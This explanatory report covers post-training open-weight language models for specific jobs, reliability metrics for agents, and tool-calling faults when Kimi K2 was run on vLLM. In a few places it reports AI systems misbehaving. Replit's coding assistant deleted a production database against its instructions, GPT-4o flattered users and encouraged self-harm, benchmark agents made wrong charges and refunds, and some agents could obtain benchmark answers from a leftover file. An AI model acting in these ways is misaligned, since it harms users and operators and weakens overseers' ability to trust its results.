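# Task-specific post-training to make open-weight language models behave predictably

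## Open-weight models, post-training and predictable behaviour

A language model is a program that generates text one small piece at a time. Training sets the billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that its behaviour depends on. An open-weight model is a language model whose developer has published its weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer of a closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access. Companies that give an open-weight model a particular job, such as answering a shop's customers or reading invoices, often train it further so that it follows the rules of that job. They want this training to raise the model's average score, but they also want to know, before deploying it, what it will do and how often and how badly it will fail.

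Open-weight models are less open than open-source ones. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, notes that developers may withhold the training data, source code and training methods, and that some licences restrict commercial use. None of the sixteen notable releases examined in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A company that builds on such a model can inspect all its weights but cannot look up what data it was trained on.

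### What the user takes on

The provider of a closed model runs it for customers, but users of an open-weight model have to run it themselves or pay another company to do so. This involves loading the weights onto suitable processors, running the software that turns each request into the model's input format, and keeping the service up when traffic rises. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), a study of traffic on a platform that connects developers to models from many labs, counts 131 companies serving models there, up from 78 during the year. Several of them often serve the same model, and the choice of company can also change the answers.

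Closed providers also filter harmful requests and outputs, check who their customers are, and watch traffic for misuse. Little of this carries over to open-weight models, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. A developer can release a filter with the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can switch it off, and the developer cannot monitor use centrally. An honest company using such a model therefore has only the safeguards it installs. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives the example of a defence analyst whose model runs on an air-gapped network. Because such a network has no outside connection, nobody beyond it would notice a bad answer.

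In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which users download more than three million times a month. OpenAI has no reliable way to recall those copies. But this also makes a downloaded model more predictable, because only its operator can change it.

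The conditions in which the model is used can still change. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) distinguishes changes in the inputs, where the right answers stay the same (a supplier adopts a new invoice layout), from changes in the right answers (a tax rate rises). Automatic monitoring can often detect changes in the inputs. When the right answers change, fixing the model usually requires newly labelled examples, which cost money. The operator of an open-weight model has to watch for both kinds of change.

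Developers report more trouble with running open models than with the models' quality. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 27% of 1,411 respondents named computing costs as a challenge, 26% security, privacy or compliance, 24% maintenance and updates, and 23% deployment and hosting, while 17% said the models performed too poorly. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla, which advocates open AI, attributes this gap to tooling, and the survey responses are consistent with that explanation.

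### Who builds on open-weight models

Many companies post-train open-weight models anyway. The families they build on include China's Qwen (Alibaba), Kimi (Moonshot), GLM (Zhipu) and DeepSeek, and the United States' Nemotron (Nvidia), gpt-oss (OpenAI) and Gemma (Google). Nvidia introduced Nemotron 4, the newest Nemotron generation, at the start of December 2026 (Martindale, 2026, *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super*).

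Airbnb, for example, runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one Qwen model summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The food delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimates that replacing one model inside a larger system could take six months.

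Companies most readily name cost as their motive for using open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report that treats Chinese models as a security risk, found that American businesses choose them because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with the leading American systems. AT&T plans to hold its employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI models flat by using more open models such as Nemotron, according to The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills*. Falconer (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, puts more weight on control over where data goes, how the model behaves and what happens if a vendor changes its terms. Falconer works for the software company Confluent, but others describe customers with the same concerns. A research director at the Allen Institute for AI told Kulp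 (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, that interest comes mainly from regulated industries such as finance and healthcare, which need to keep data on their own premises, and from firms that have finished prototyping and want to cut costs at scale.

How widely open-weight models are used depends on the measure. On OpenRouter, their share of tokens (the words or pieces of words that models read and write) rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026, but closed models still accounted for nearly three quarters of spending. The open-weight share is lower among business customers of the data company Databricks. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) reports that, on models Databricks hosts, it rose from 7.3% of tokens in July 2026 to 30.9% in early November, levelling off from September.

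Token counts somewhat overstate the adoption of open-weight models, because a few automated jobs can consume enormous amounts of text. Spending understates it. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, told the House investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. When Kulp interviewed executives in August 2026, open-weight models were still far from the norm in large companies, and most of those executives were experimenting with them. Heavy use by a minority of firms would explain all of these figures.

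### From text predictor to task model

Training a model for a job like Airbnb's takes several stages. In pretraining, the developer trains it on a vast body of text to predict the next token. The result, a base model, continues text plausibly but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may produce five more, as a web page might. Post-training is all the training that comes after this and shapes how the model behaves. The developer first does a general round, which turns the base model into the released model that people download. A company can then do a second round for its own job, which produces a task model. Scale AI, which sells this second round, describes it in *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) as teaching an existing model a specific job. This report calls the second round task-specific alignment when it covers the rules of the job, such as when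 to answer, refuse, ask a question or hand over to a person.

The general round of post-training has grown far more elaborate. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) traces the change from the three steps of OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 to recipes of 2026 in which a developer trains many specialist models and merges them back into one. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that Lambert cites, estimates that post-training took up 55% of the combined computing of Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026, up from 5% in early 2024, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. Those two companies mostly sell closed models, so the figures are weak evidence of what Alibaba or Nvidia spends, but they do show that developers now think much of a model's useful behaviour comes from post-training.

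A task model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its instructions and tools and carries out its actions. The model only produces text. To look up an order, it emits a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and its inputs ("find order 4417"), and the harness runs the search and returns the result as more text. Performance therefore depends on both the model and the harness. Databricks tests models for its coding comparison in two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, and shows each model in the one that gives the better balance of cost and quality.

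Four kinds of training can change what the model does inside that software.

Continued pretraining trains a model further on next-token prediction, using text from one field, such as court decisions or medical records. It needs a lot of text but no labels, because the next token in the document is the correct answer. It can teach the model the field's vocabulary, facts and usual patterns of argument. It teaches little about how to behave, because a court decision contains no examples of a model declining to give advice. It can also weaken abilities the model already had.

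Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses. The data are requests paired with good answers or, for a model that uses tools, recordings of whole sessions, including every tool call. A modest number of carefully prepared examples can be enough to change format, tone and procedure. However, the model also learns the mistakes in the examples, and it sees only situations that the people or programs that produced them encountered.

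Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, to make the preferred kind more likely. It is useful for the many requests where nobody can write the one ideal answer but most people can tell which of two answers is better. It suits matters of degree, such as how cautious or brief to be. The common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on the pairs directly, whereas InstructGPT's older method first trained a separate model to predict people's preferences. Because preferences are only relative, a model cannot learn a rule of the job from a pair in which both responses break it.

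Reinforcement learning (RL) requires tasks and a way to score attempts at them, but no example answers. The scorer may be a program that checks the result or another model that judges it. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each complete attempt, with all its actions, is called a rollout. Because the model practises on its own attempts, RL can teach things that are hard to teach with examples, such as how to recover from a failed search or when to stop. It also takes a lot of computing time. In one day of a Microsoft training run that Lambert cites, the median rollout took two minutes and a single turn for instruction-following problems, but 93 minutes and 249 turns for software engineering. Another difficulty is that the model learns whatever the score rewards, which may differ from what the designers intended.

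Any of these methods can update all of a model's weights, or keep those fixed and train only a small set of added weights, called a low-rank adapter (LoRA). People call almost every combination of method and trained weights "fine-tuning", and Afdideh and colleagues complain, with some justification, that readers can no longer tell from the word what changed.

### Predictable behaviour

Here, a model's behaviour is predictable if an operator can anticipate it from testing before deployment, including how often and how badly the model will fail. Predictability differs from accuracy. Suppose two models each misread 50 of 1,000 invoices. The first misreads all 50 handwritten invoices and no printed ones, while the second's errors follow no clear pattern. The models are equally accurate, but an operator can better anticipate which invoices the first will misread.

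Both models are 95% accurate. With the first, the company sends the 50 handwritten invoices to a clerk, and no errors remain. With the second, a clerk who checks 50 invoices at random will catch two or three errors on average, and has to check all 1,000 to catch every error. If a new supplier doubles the share of handwritten invoices, the first model's error rate will double too, but the company can predict this and hire accordingly.

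The second model is still partly predictable. If its error rate stays at 5%, the company can budget for the losses, though it cannot predict which invoices will cause them. The first model is useful only once somebody has sorted its errors by type of invoice. Until then, the two models look identical. The error rate also does not measure how serious the errors are. Reading 1,000 euros as 10,000 does more harm than misspelling a street name. Researchers have begun to score the predictability and severity of errors separately from accuracy.

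### Why general training leaves gaps

A shop might let its support model issue refunds but require a person to handle any above 200 euros. The developer that trained the released model did not know about this rule. It trained the model to be helpful, and refunding a customer for a broken 300-euro appliance seems helpful. Another shop may want the model to do exactly that, and no general training recipe could teach both policies. NVIDIA, which publishes open-weight models and also sells the means to adapt them, acknowledges that such models do not always match a company's own safety policies.

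The training data probably also lacked the shop's refund tool, the tool's error messages, and the odd cases that staff know from experience, such as a customer returning a gift that someone else paid for. The model will handle each of these by generalising from the data it was trained on. Developers rarely publish that data, so the shop can't look up how much its own situations differ from the training examples and has to test the model on them.

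An average score is a poor measure of predictable behaviour. If one request in 200 is of a kind the model always gets wrong, a random test set of 200 requests would contain no such request more than a third of the time. Even a very large test would show a loss of only half a percentage point. At Airbnb's volume of 80,000 exchanges a day, the same fault would occur 400 times a day.

A low error rate matters more in long tasks. In October 2026, customers whose use OpenRouter classified as agentic, meaning that software calls the model repeatedly to complete a task, averaged 112 turns per conversation, compared with 6 for use that looked human. If a model mishandled 1% of turns, and the errors were independent, about two thirds of 112-turn conversations would contain at least one error. Whether an error does any damage depends on the task and on whether the model detects it.

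### What can be fixed without training

Training is slow to set up and can have legal consequences. Afdideh and colleagues note that under the EU's AI Act, a company that fine-tunes another firm's model may, depending on context, take on obligations like those of the model's provider. Most operators therefore try other methods first, which is often the right choice.

A better prompt can fix a missing instruction, such as when the model issues large refunds because nobody told it about the 200-euro limit. Retrieval fixes missing or outdated facts. The harness searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages, and the company can update the collection by replacing a file. Both methods add text to what the model reads without changing its weights, so the model may still fail to act on a rule or fact it has been given, particularly late in a long conversation.

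With output constraints, software can force a tool call into a valid format, reject a call to a tool that does not exist, or block any refund above the limit, whatever the model has written. These constraints are more dependable than any amount of training for rules that a program can check. But they can't enforce rules that require judgement, and a correctly formatted refund can still go to the wrong customer.

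A stronger model helps when the job is too hard for the current one, but it will have no more information about the shop's rules, and a higher price doesn't reliably mean better performance. In the Databricks coding tests that Le Monde Informatique describes, two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5, both passed 89.1% of tasks, but Luna cost an average of 5 cents per task and Opus 1.62 dollars. The head of the software company DevRev told Gillin that open-weight and leading closed models scored almost the same on his company's own benchmark of business tasks. DevRev has a product to sell, and its comparison concerns average accuracy, but if it is right, switching models will often leave the operator with a similar number of failures on different tasks.

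Task-specific training is most justified when a model has the instructions, facts and ability it needs but still behaves correctly only most of the time.

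## Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, developed metrics that score reliability separately from accuracy. They work at Princeton University and study agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out tasks of many steps. After comparing how engineers judge reliability in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car making, they divided it into four parts:

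- **Consistency:** whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- **Robustness:** whether it keeps working when something changes that should not matter, such as the wording of a request.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence forecasts its success.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks the rules of the job, and how severe the violations are.

Predictability in this sense is narrower than predictable behaviour, because it covers only what the agent reports about itself.

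### How the metrics work

To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs each of $T$ tasks several times and records the agent's success rate $\hat{p}_t$ on each task:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{(2\hat{p}_1 - 1)^2 + (2\hat{p}_2 - 1)^2 + \dots + (2\hat{p}_T - 1)^2}{T}$$

A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way, whether in success or failure, and 0 if exactly half the runs succeed.

Suppose agent A always solves the same 8 of 10 tasks and always fails the other two, while agent B solves each of the 10 with probability 0.8. Both average 80%, but outcome consistency is 1 for agent A and $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$ for agent B. A related measure, pass^k, is the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of $k$ attempts. For eight attempts, it is 80% for agent A and $0.8^8$, or about 17%, for agent B. If one success in eight were enough, agent B would score higher, because it would solve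 almost every task at least once. That standard may suit a programmer who can try again and keep the version that works, but a customer asking for a refund usually gets one attempt.

Outcome consistency compares repeated runs of a single task, but operators mostly deal with new tasks. The two invoice models described earlier could both score 1 if each misread the same 50 invoices on every run, even though only one model's errors follow a pattern.

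Prompt robustness compares accuracy on reworded instructions with accuracy on the originals, and caps the result at 1:

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{reworded}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{original}}},\ 1\right)$$

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when the wording changes scores 0.9. Because the formula uses averages, an agent still scores 1 if the new wording makes it fail five tasks it had solved and solve five others it had failed.

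For predictability, the tester asks the agent after each task how confident it is that it succeeded. The tester then sorts the $N$ tasks into bins by stated confidence, ten of them according to Princeton's *Methodology* page. In each bin $b$, which holds $n_b$ tasks, the tester compares the average confidence $\bar{c}_b$ with the share of tasks solved $\bar{y}_b$:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\right|$$

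The calibration score is 1 minus this error. An agent that reports 95% confidence on every task and solves 80% of them has an error of 0.15. If it reported 80% every time, the error would be zero, but its confidence still wouldn't help identify the failures. A separate metric, discrimination, measures the chance that a solved task received higher confidence than a failed one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

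The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. With $c_i$ as the confidence on task $i$ and $y_i$ as 1 for success or 0 for failure, it is

$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Agent A could score a perfect 1 by reporting full confidence on the eight tasks it always solves and zero confidence on the two it always fails. No task is harder than the others for Agent B, so unless it can spot mistakes in a finished attempt, its best policy is to report 80% every time, which scores 0.84.

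The safety score multiplies the frequency of violations by their severity:

$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}})$$

$S_{\text{comp}}$ is the share of tasks without a violation. $S_{\text{harm}}$ is 1 minus the average severity across tasks with a violation, where each task's worst violation counts as 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high).

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out and treat it as a separate condition that an agent has to meet, because severe violations are rare and averages conceal rare events. Suppose an agent commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks and no violations in the rest. Its safety score is 0.99, and if safety made up a quarter of that average, those violations would lower the overall score by only 0.0025. Yet one of them might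 be like the time Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database against its instructions. The safety score also conceals severity, though to a lesser degree. Low-severity violations in 4% of tasks also produce 0.99, so an operator needs to look at frequency and severity separately.

### What 15 closed models scored

The study tested 15 models on two benchmarks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between March 2024 and May 2026, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None is open-weight. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. The second, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

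Each agent attempted each task five times. When a model allowed it, the team set the temperature to zero so the model always chose its most probable next token. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers. The team also had GPT-4o write five versions of each instruction, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those of real users. In other runs, the team changed date formats and the names of tool inputs, and made tool calls fail at random. GPT-4o then judged from the records of the runs whether the agent had broken any rules.

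The 15 agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* range in accuracy from 16.7% to 80.0%. Their scores on the other metrics range as follows.

| Part | Metric | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| | Same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| | Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| | Similar cost and time | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | Failing tools | 0.81 | 1.00 |
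| | Changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| | Reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| | Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| | Brier score | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Safety | Tasks without a violation | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| | Mildness of violations | 0.39 | 0.88 |

The agents chose similar actions from run to run but were less consistent in the order they took them, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

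The agents' high scores when tools fail are weaker evidence of reliability than they appear, because only about 2% of calls would have reached the agent as lasting failures. The test software made 20% of calls fail, but according to the paper's pseudocode, it then retried each failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. Rewording the tasks was a harder test. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy from it on τ-bench, but several lost much more on GAIA. The researchers think this is because τ-bench's airline tasks allow few valid sequences of tool calls, whereas a slight misreading in an open web search can send the agent down a completely different path.

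Newer models were much better calibrated than older ones, but their discrimination did not improve as reliably. On τ-bench, most models' stated confidence was no better than chance at identifying the tasks they had failed. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. An airline could not have used most of these agents' stated confidence to decide which doubtful refunds to send to a person. On the tracker's figures, only three of the 15 agents have a better Brier score than they would have had by reporting their average accuracy as their confidence on every task.

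Newer models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation in the airline tasks. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, but the tracker gives nine of the 15 agents an average severity above the weight for a medium violation.

### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

The study found that over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors.

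Some of the metrics depend on accuracy, although the paper describes them as independent of it, and this finding rests partly on that independence. An agent with average accuracy $a$ cannot have an outcome consistency below $(2a-1)^2$, so the minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.81 at 95%. Very inaccurate agents also score well because they fail consistently. The least accurate agent in the study has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80, while an agent with 50.3% accuracy has the lowest, 0.55. The Brier score depends on accuracy even more directly, and equals it when an agent always reports full confidence.

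Across the 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and the overall reliability score is about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. More accurate agents were therefore almost always more reliable. But reliability rose more slowly than accuracy, with 10 more percentage points of accuracy corresponding to an increase of only about 0.026 in the reliability score. The two scales are hard to compare, though, because robustness makes up a third of the reliability score and every agent's average robustness was already at least 0.84, which left little room for improvement. Measured by distance from a perfect score, reliability lags only slightly. Between the least and the most reliable agent, the failure rate falls by 70%, from 83.3% to 25.4%, and the shortfall in reliability falls by 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13.

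The choice of weights also matters. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan report in *New Paper*, their post about the study, that they fixed the list of metrics before running any experiments, so they could not have picked metrics to produce the result. Weighting those metrics equally is still a matter of judgement. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, objected that a bank and a research assistant would need different weights, and that the team had not checked whether the metrics overlap. If they do, the average counts the same property twice. The reviewer also questioned using one language model to judge the harm another had done, and relying on self-reported confidence, which can change with the wording of the question. The review was favourable overall and accepted the main finding.

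Readers of the preprint then found a mistake in the formula for outcome consistency. It gave 0 to any task whose five runs did not all end the same way, even if four succeeded. Agent B would average about 0.33 under the old formula and about 0.49 under the new one. The new figure is above its true value of 0.36 because so few runs make an agent look more consistent than it is. The post's range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency comes from the old formula. The team also discovered that agents on GAIA could get the answers from a file the test software had left accessible or from websites that host copies of the benchmark. It blocked access to both, corrected the formula and added newer models, and the overall trend remained.

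A more basic objection is that reliability will stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this in principle. They estimate that high-stakes work without supervision would require between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy for this to happen, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. They acknowledge that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they don't expect progress to continue at that rate because they think cutting failures from 1% to 0.1% is about as hard as cutting them from 10% to 1%.

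Reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy regardless of the trend. The most accurate agent in the study, at 80.0%, has a discrimination score of 0.54, barely better than chance, while another with 74.6% accuracy scores 0.75. A company that wants its agent to hand doubtful cases to a person might do better with the less accurate agent, but would not learn this from the accuracy figures.

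### Evidence on open-weight models

These scores do not carry over to open-weight models, which are trained differently and often run on their operators' own servers. The evidence on those models is narrower and mostly concerns how prompts affect them. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and separators, and found differences of up to 76 percentage points in the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 13B. That model is now several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to current models.

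In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) tested newer models in October and November 2026 to see how much a model relies on a description of its task and how much on examples. A company's instructions to its model are mostly description, while the earlier turns of a conversation can act as examples.

To have a correct answer to compare with, they used a simple task with numbers. The prompt lists some numbers from a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 60 and asks for the next one. The mean is hidden, but some prompts describe it, for instance as coming from a distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 10. The best prediction combines the mean in the description, $m$, with the average $\bar{y}$ of the $n$ examples:

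$$\text{prediction} = \frac{c\,m + n\,\bar{y}}{c + n}$$

Here $c$ is the number of examples the description is worth. It equals $60^2$ divided by the square of the description's standard deviation, so the description above is worth $3600/100 = 36$ examples. A model that has seen only one example should give the description $36/37$, or 97%, of the weight.

The researchers then measured how much the description helped each model by counting how many extra examples the model needed to predict equally well without it. They tested six open-weight models on 2,000 tasks with reasoning switched off, so the models answered without first working through the problem in writing. The description should have been worth 36 examples, but it was worth 7.6 to Microsoft's Phi-4, 5.3 to the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 32B, 4.0 to Qwen3.5 9B, 2.8 to gpt-oss-20b, 1.8 to Google's Gemma 4 12B and 1.4 to Gemma 4 31B.

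When the description was of the wrong task, relying too little on it gave these models smaller errors than a predictor that trusted it fully. But an operator who has written a precise and correct rule wants the model to follow it, even when earlier turns suggest a different one.

The wording of the description also made a large difference. When the prompt contains one example and a description as informative as one example, the description should get half the weight. Gemma 4 12B gave the description 34% of the weight when the prompt spelled out the distribution, but 100% when the prompt said the mean was "about" one number, "give or take" another. Two other wordings also got 100%. The informal wordings don't define an exact distribution, so some of the difference may be due to their meaning. But no wording made any of the six models adjust as much as it should have to the description's precision.

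Reasoning removed most of the problem for Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B, which then predicted almost as well as the formula. gpt-oss-20b also improved but made arithmetic mistakes, such as swapping the two weights, in about 2% of its replies to prompts with a description. A smaller model, Olmo 3 7B Think, often repeated the mean from the description without using the examples. The open-weight runs with and without reasoning also differed in software and settings, so reasoning may not account for the whole improvement. However, the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same shortfall when the researchers turned off reasoning and changed nothing else.

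Reasoning also made Qwen3.5 9B repeat itself until it hit the length limit in 2,305 of 7,800 replies (30%) when the temperature was zero. Nearly all of these replies finished when the researchers reran them once with the developer's recommended settings, which make the choice of tokens partly random. Setting the temperature to zero to make a model more predictable can therefore make it fail more often.

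Predicting numbers is very different from handling refunds, and Nguyen and colleagues did not measure pass^k. To find an open-weight model's pass^k, operators have to run the model repeatedly on their own tasks. The researchers did run Olmo 3 7B Think twice on the same prompts at temperature zero, using different graphics processors. The two runs gave the same final number on only half the prompts.

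## Kimi K2 on different servers

The same weights can behave very differently on different servers. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a case from late 2025 involving Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot also sells access to the model on its own servers. An engineer loaded the published weights into vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, and tried to match the results of Moonshot's service on a test of 4,000 requests. Each request contains a conversation and a list of available tools, and the model should either call a tool or answer in plain text, depending on the request.

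On Moonshot's service, the model made 1,286 tool calls, all in a valid format. The first run on vLLM produced only 218 valid calls, mostly because the model attempted only 248. On most of the requests where it should have used a tool, it wrote text instead. The engineer traced the problem to three faults in the software around the model, though a company seeing these results could easily have concluded that Kimi K2 needed training in when to use tools.

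### Three faults around the model

A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, so software must first convert the conversation, including instructions and tool results, into one. It follows the model's chat template, which the developer usually publishes with the weights. The template adds special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends and whose turn it is. Templates differ between model families, and a model learns to respond to its own during post-training.

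The first fault cut off the end of the prompt. After the user's last message, a Kimi K2 prompt should end with a token that opens a new turn, the word `assistant` and a token that opens the message, so that the model writes the assistant's reply next. Software requests this ending with the setting `add_generation_prompt`. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the settings that a model's template code explicitly lists, but Kimi's code accepted this one through a catch-all parameter. vLLM therefore dropped the setting without an error message, so the prompt ended after the user's message. The model then continued the conversation as loose text and often never started a tool call.

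The engineer found this by building the prompt separately, with the ending included, and sending the finished text to vLLM. Most of the failures disappeared. Moonshot then listed the setting explicitly in its files.

The second fault affected earlier turns of the conversation. When the assistant has called a tool without writing any text, the text part of that message is empty (`''`). vLLM converts messages to a common internal format, which turns the empty text into a list:

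`[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`

Kimi's template could handle only plain text, so it copied this list into the prompt character by character. As a result, the prompt contained a fragment of program code where there should have been nothing. Moonshot changed the template to accept both plain text and lists.

The third fault was in the parser, the part of the server that finds tool calls in the model's output. Every call by Kimi K2 should have an identifier such as `functions.search:2`, but the model sometimes wrote `search:2`. vLLM's parser looked for the tool's name after the full stop, so it discarded calls whose identifiers had no full stop, even if everything else was correct. The model had copied the irregular form from earlier calls in the conversation, which had identifiers like `search:0`. Moonshot's service renames old identifiers before the model processes them, and the company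 advises other operators to do the same. Fixing the first two faults also made irregular identifiers rarer.

| | Moonshot's service | vLLM, first run | vLLM, after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Format accuracy | 100% | 88% | 76% |

The post gives two counts of valid calls after the fixes, 1,007 in its table and 971 in its text. The table's count matches the reported format accuracy of 76%.

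To judge whether the model calls tools at the right time, the test compares each response with one from Moonshot's service. Precision is the share of the model's calls that fall on requests where Moonshot's service also made a call. Recall is the share of the service's calls that the model matched. After the fixes, precision on vLLM was 81.96% and recall 85.24%. As the comparison run contained 1,274 calls, these figures correspond to about 1,086 requests where both made a call, 239 where only the model on vLLM did and 188 where only Moonshot's service did. The F1 score combines the two:

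$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 83.57\%$$

By F1 score, the repaired server matched Moonshot's service about as closely as that service matched itself across repeated runs. The repaired server scored 83.57%. When Moonshot repeated the test on its own service, the score averaged 84% and fell as low as 82.71%, according to Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*.

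### Calls to tools that were not on offer

Format accuracy was still only 76% after the fixes. The engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that the request did not offer, such as `img_gen`, an image generator that appeared only earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's own servers have a component, the Enforcer, that makes such calls impossible. vLLM had no equivalent when the engineer ran the test. The perfect format score on Moonshot's service was therefore partly due to the Enforcer, which was not included with the downloadable weights.

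The Enforcer uses constrained decoding. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the server picks one token. With constrained decoding, the server first identifies which tokens could continue a permitted output, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest.

Suppose a request offers two tools, `search` and `send_email`, and the model has begun a tool call. For simplicity, treat each tool's name as one token. The model assigns a probability of 0.60 to `img_gen`, which it saw earlier in the conversation, 0.30 to `search` and 0.10 to `send_email`. The server blocks `img_gen`, and the probability of `search` becomes

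$$\frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.10} = 0.75$$

while that of `send_email` becomes 0.25. The model can no longer call the missing tool. But if the user asked for a picture, the model should have replied that it couldn't make one. Having already begun a call, it will now search the web or send an email. The format check counts either call as a success, even though the original error would have been easier to notice.

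Constraints can also cause failures. *The Benchmark Gap*, by Fireworks, a company that sells access to open-weight models, warns that some implementations require fields in one order and so break models that produce valid data in another. Fireworks also found constraints useful for more than tool names. When it began serving Kimi K2.5, later the base of the coding model Composer, the model occasionally ended its output while still reasoning about a tool call, so it never made the call. Fireworks now blocks the token that ends the output until the model has finished reasoning. Moonshot's service has a similar safeguard.

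### Comparing providers

Moonshot tested other providers of Kimi K2 on the same 4,000 requests, most recently on 15 November 2025. It considers an F1 score above 80% acceptable for the version of the model that the vLLM engineer used. These are some of its results:

| Provider or software | Tool calls | Format accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,274 | 100% | baseline |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | at least 80% |
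| Chutes | 1,271 | 96.7% | at least 80% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.0% | at least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | at least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

The two measures detect different faults. Every call on Groq had a valid format, but the model made too few calls or made them at the wrong times. On Together the timing was acceptable, but more than a quarter of the calls were invalid. Six of the 15 other deployments had a format accuracy between 72% and 76%, possibly because none of the six had an equivalent of the Enforcer.

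Moonshot ran the same test that day on Kimi K2 Thinking, a version that reasons before it answers. Format accuracy ranged from 83% to 100%. On Chutes the model called a tool in 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, compared with 1,958 on Moonshot's service.

Moonshot competes with these providers, and the test uses its service as the standard. A provider whose copy chose better moments to call a tool would lose points for differing from Moonshot's. Neither measure checks whether the model chose the right tool or gave it the right inputs. But the test is good at finding faulty deployments, because a correctly installed copy of the weights should behave much like the original. Operators can run part of the test themselves with *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version for the open-source testing tool EvalScope. It includes 2,000 of the requests for Kimi K2 Thinking and sets the lowest acceptable F1 score at 73%.

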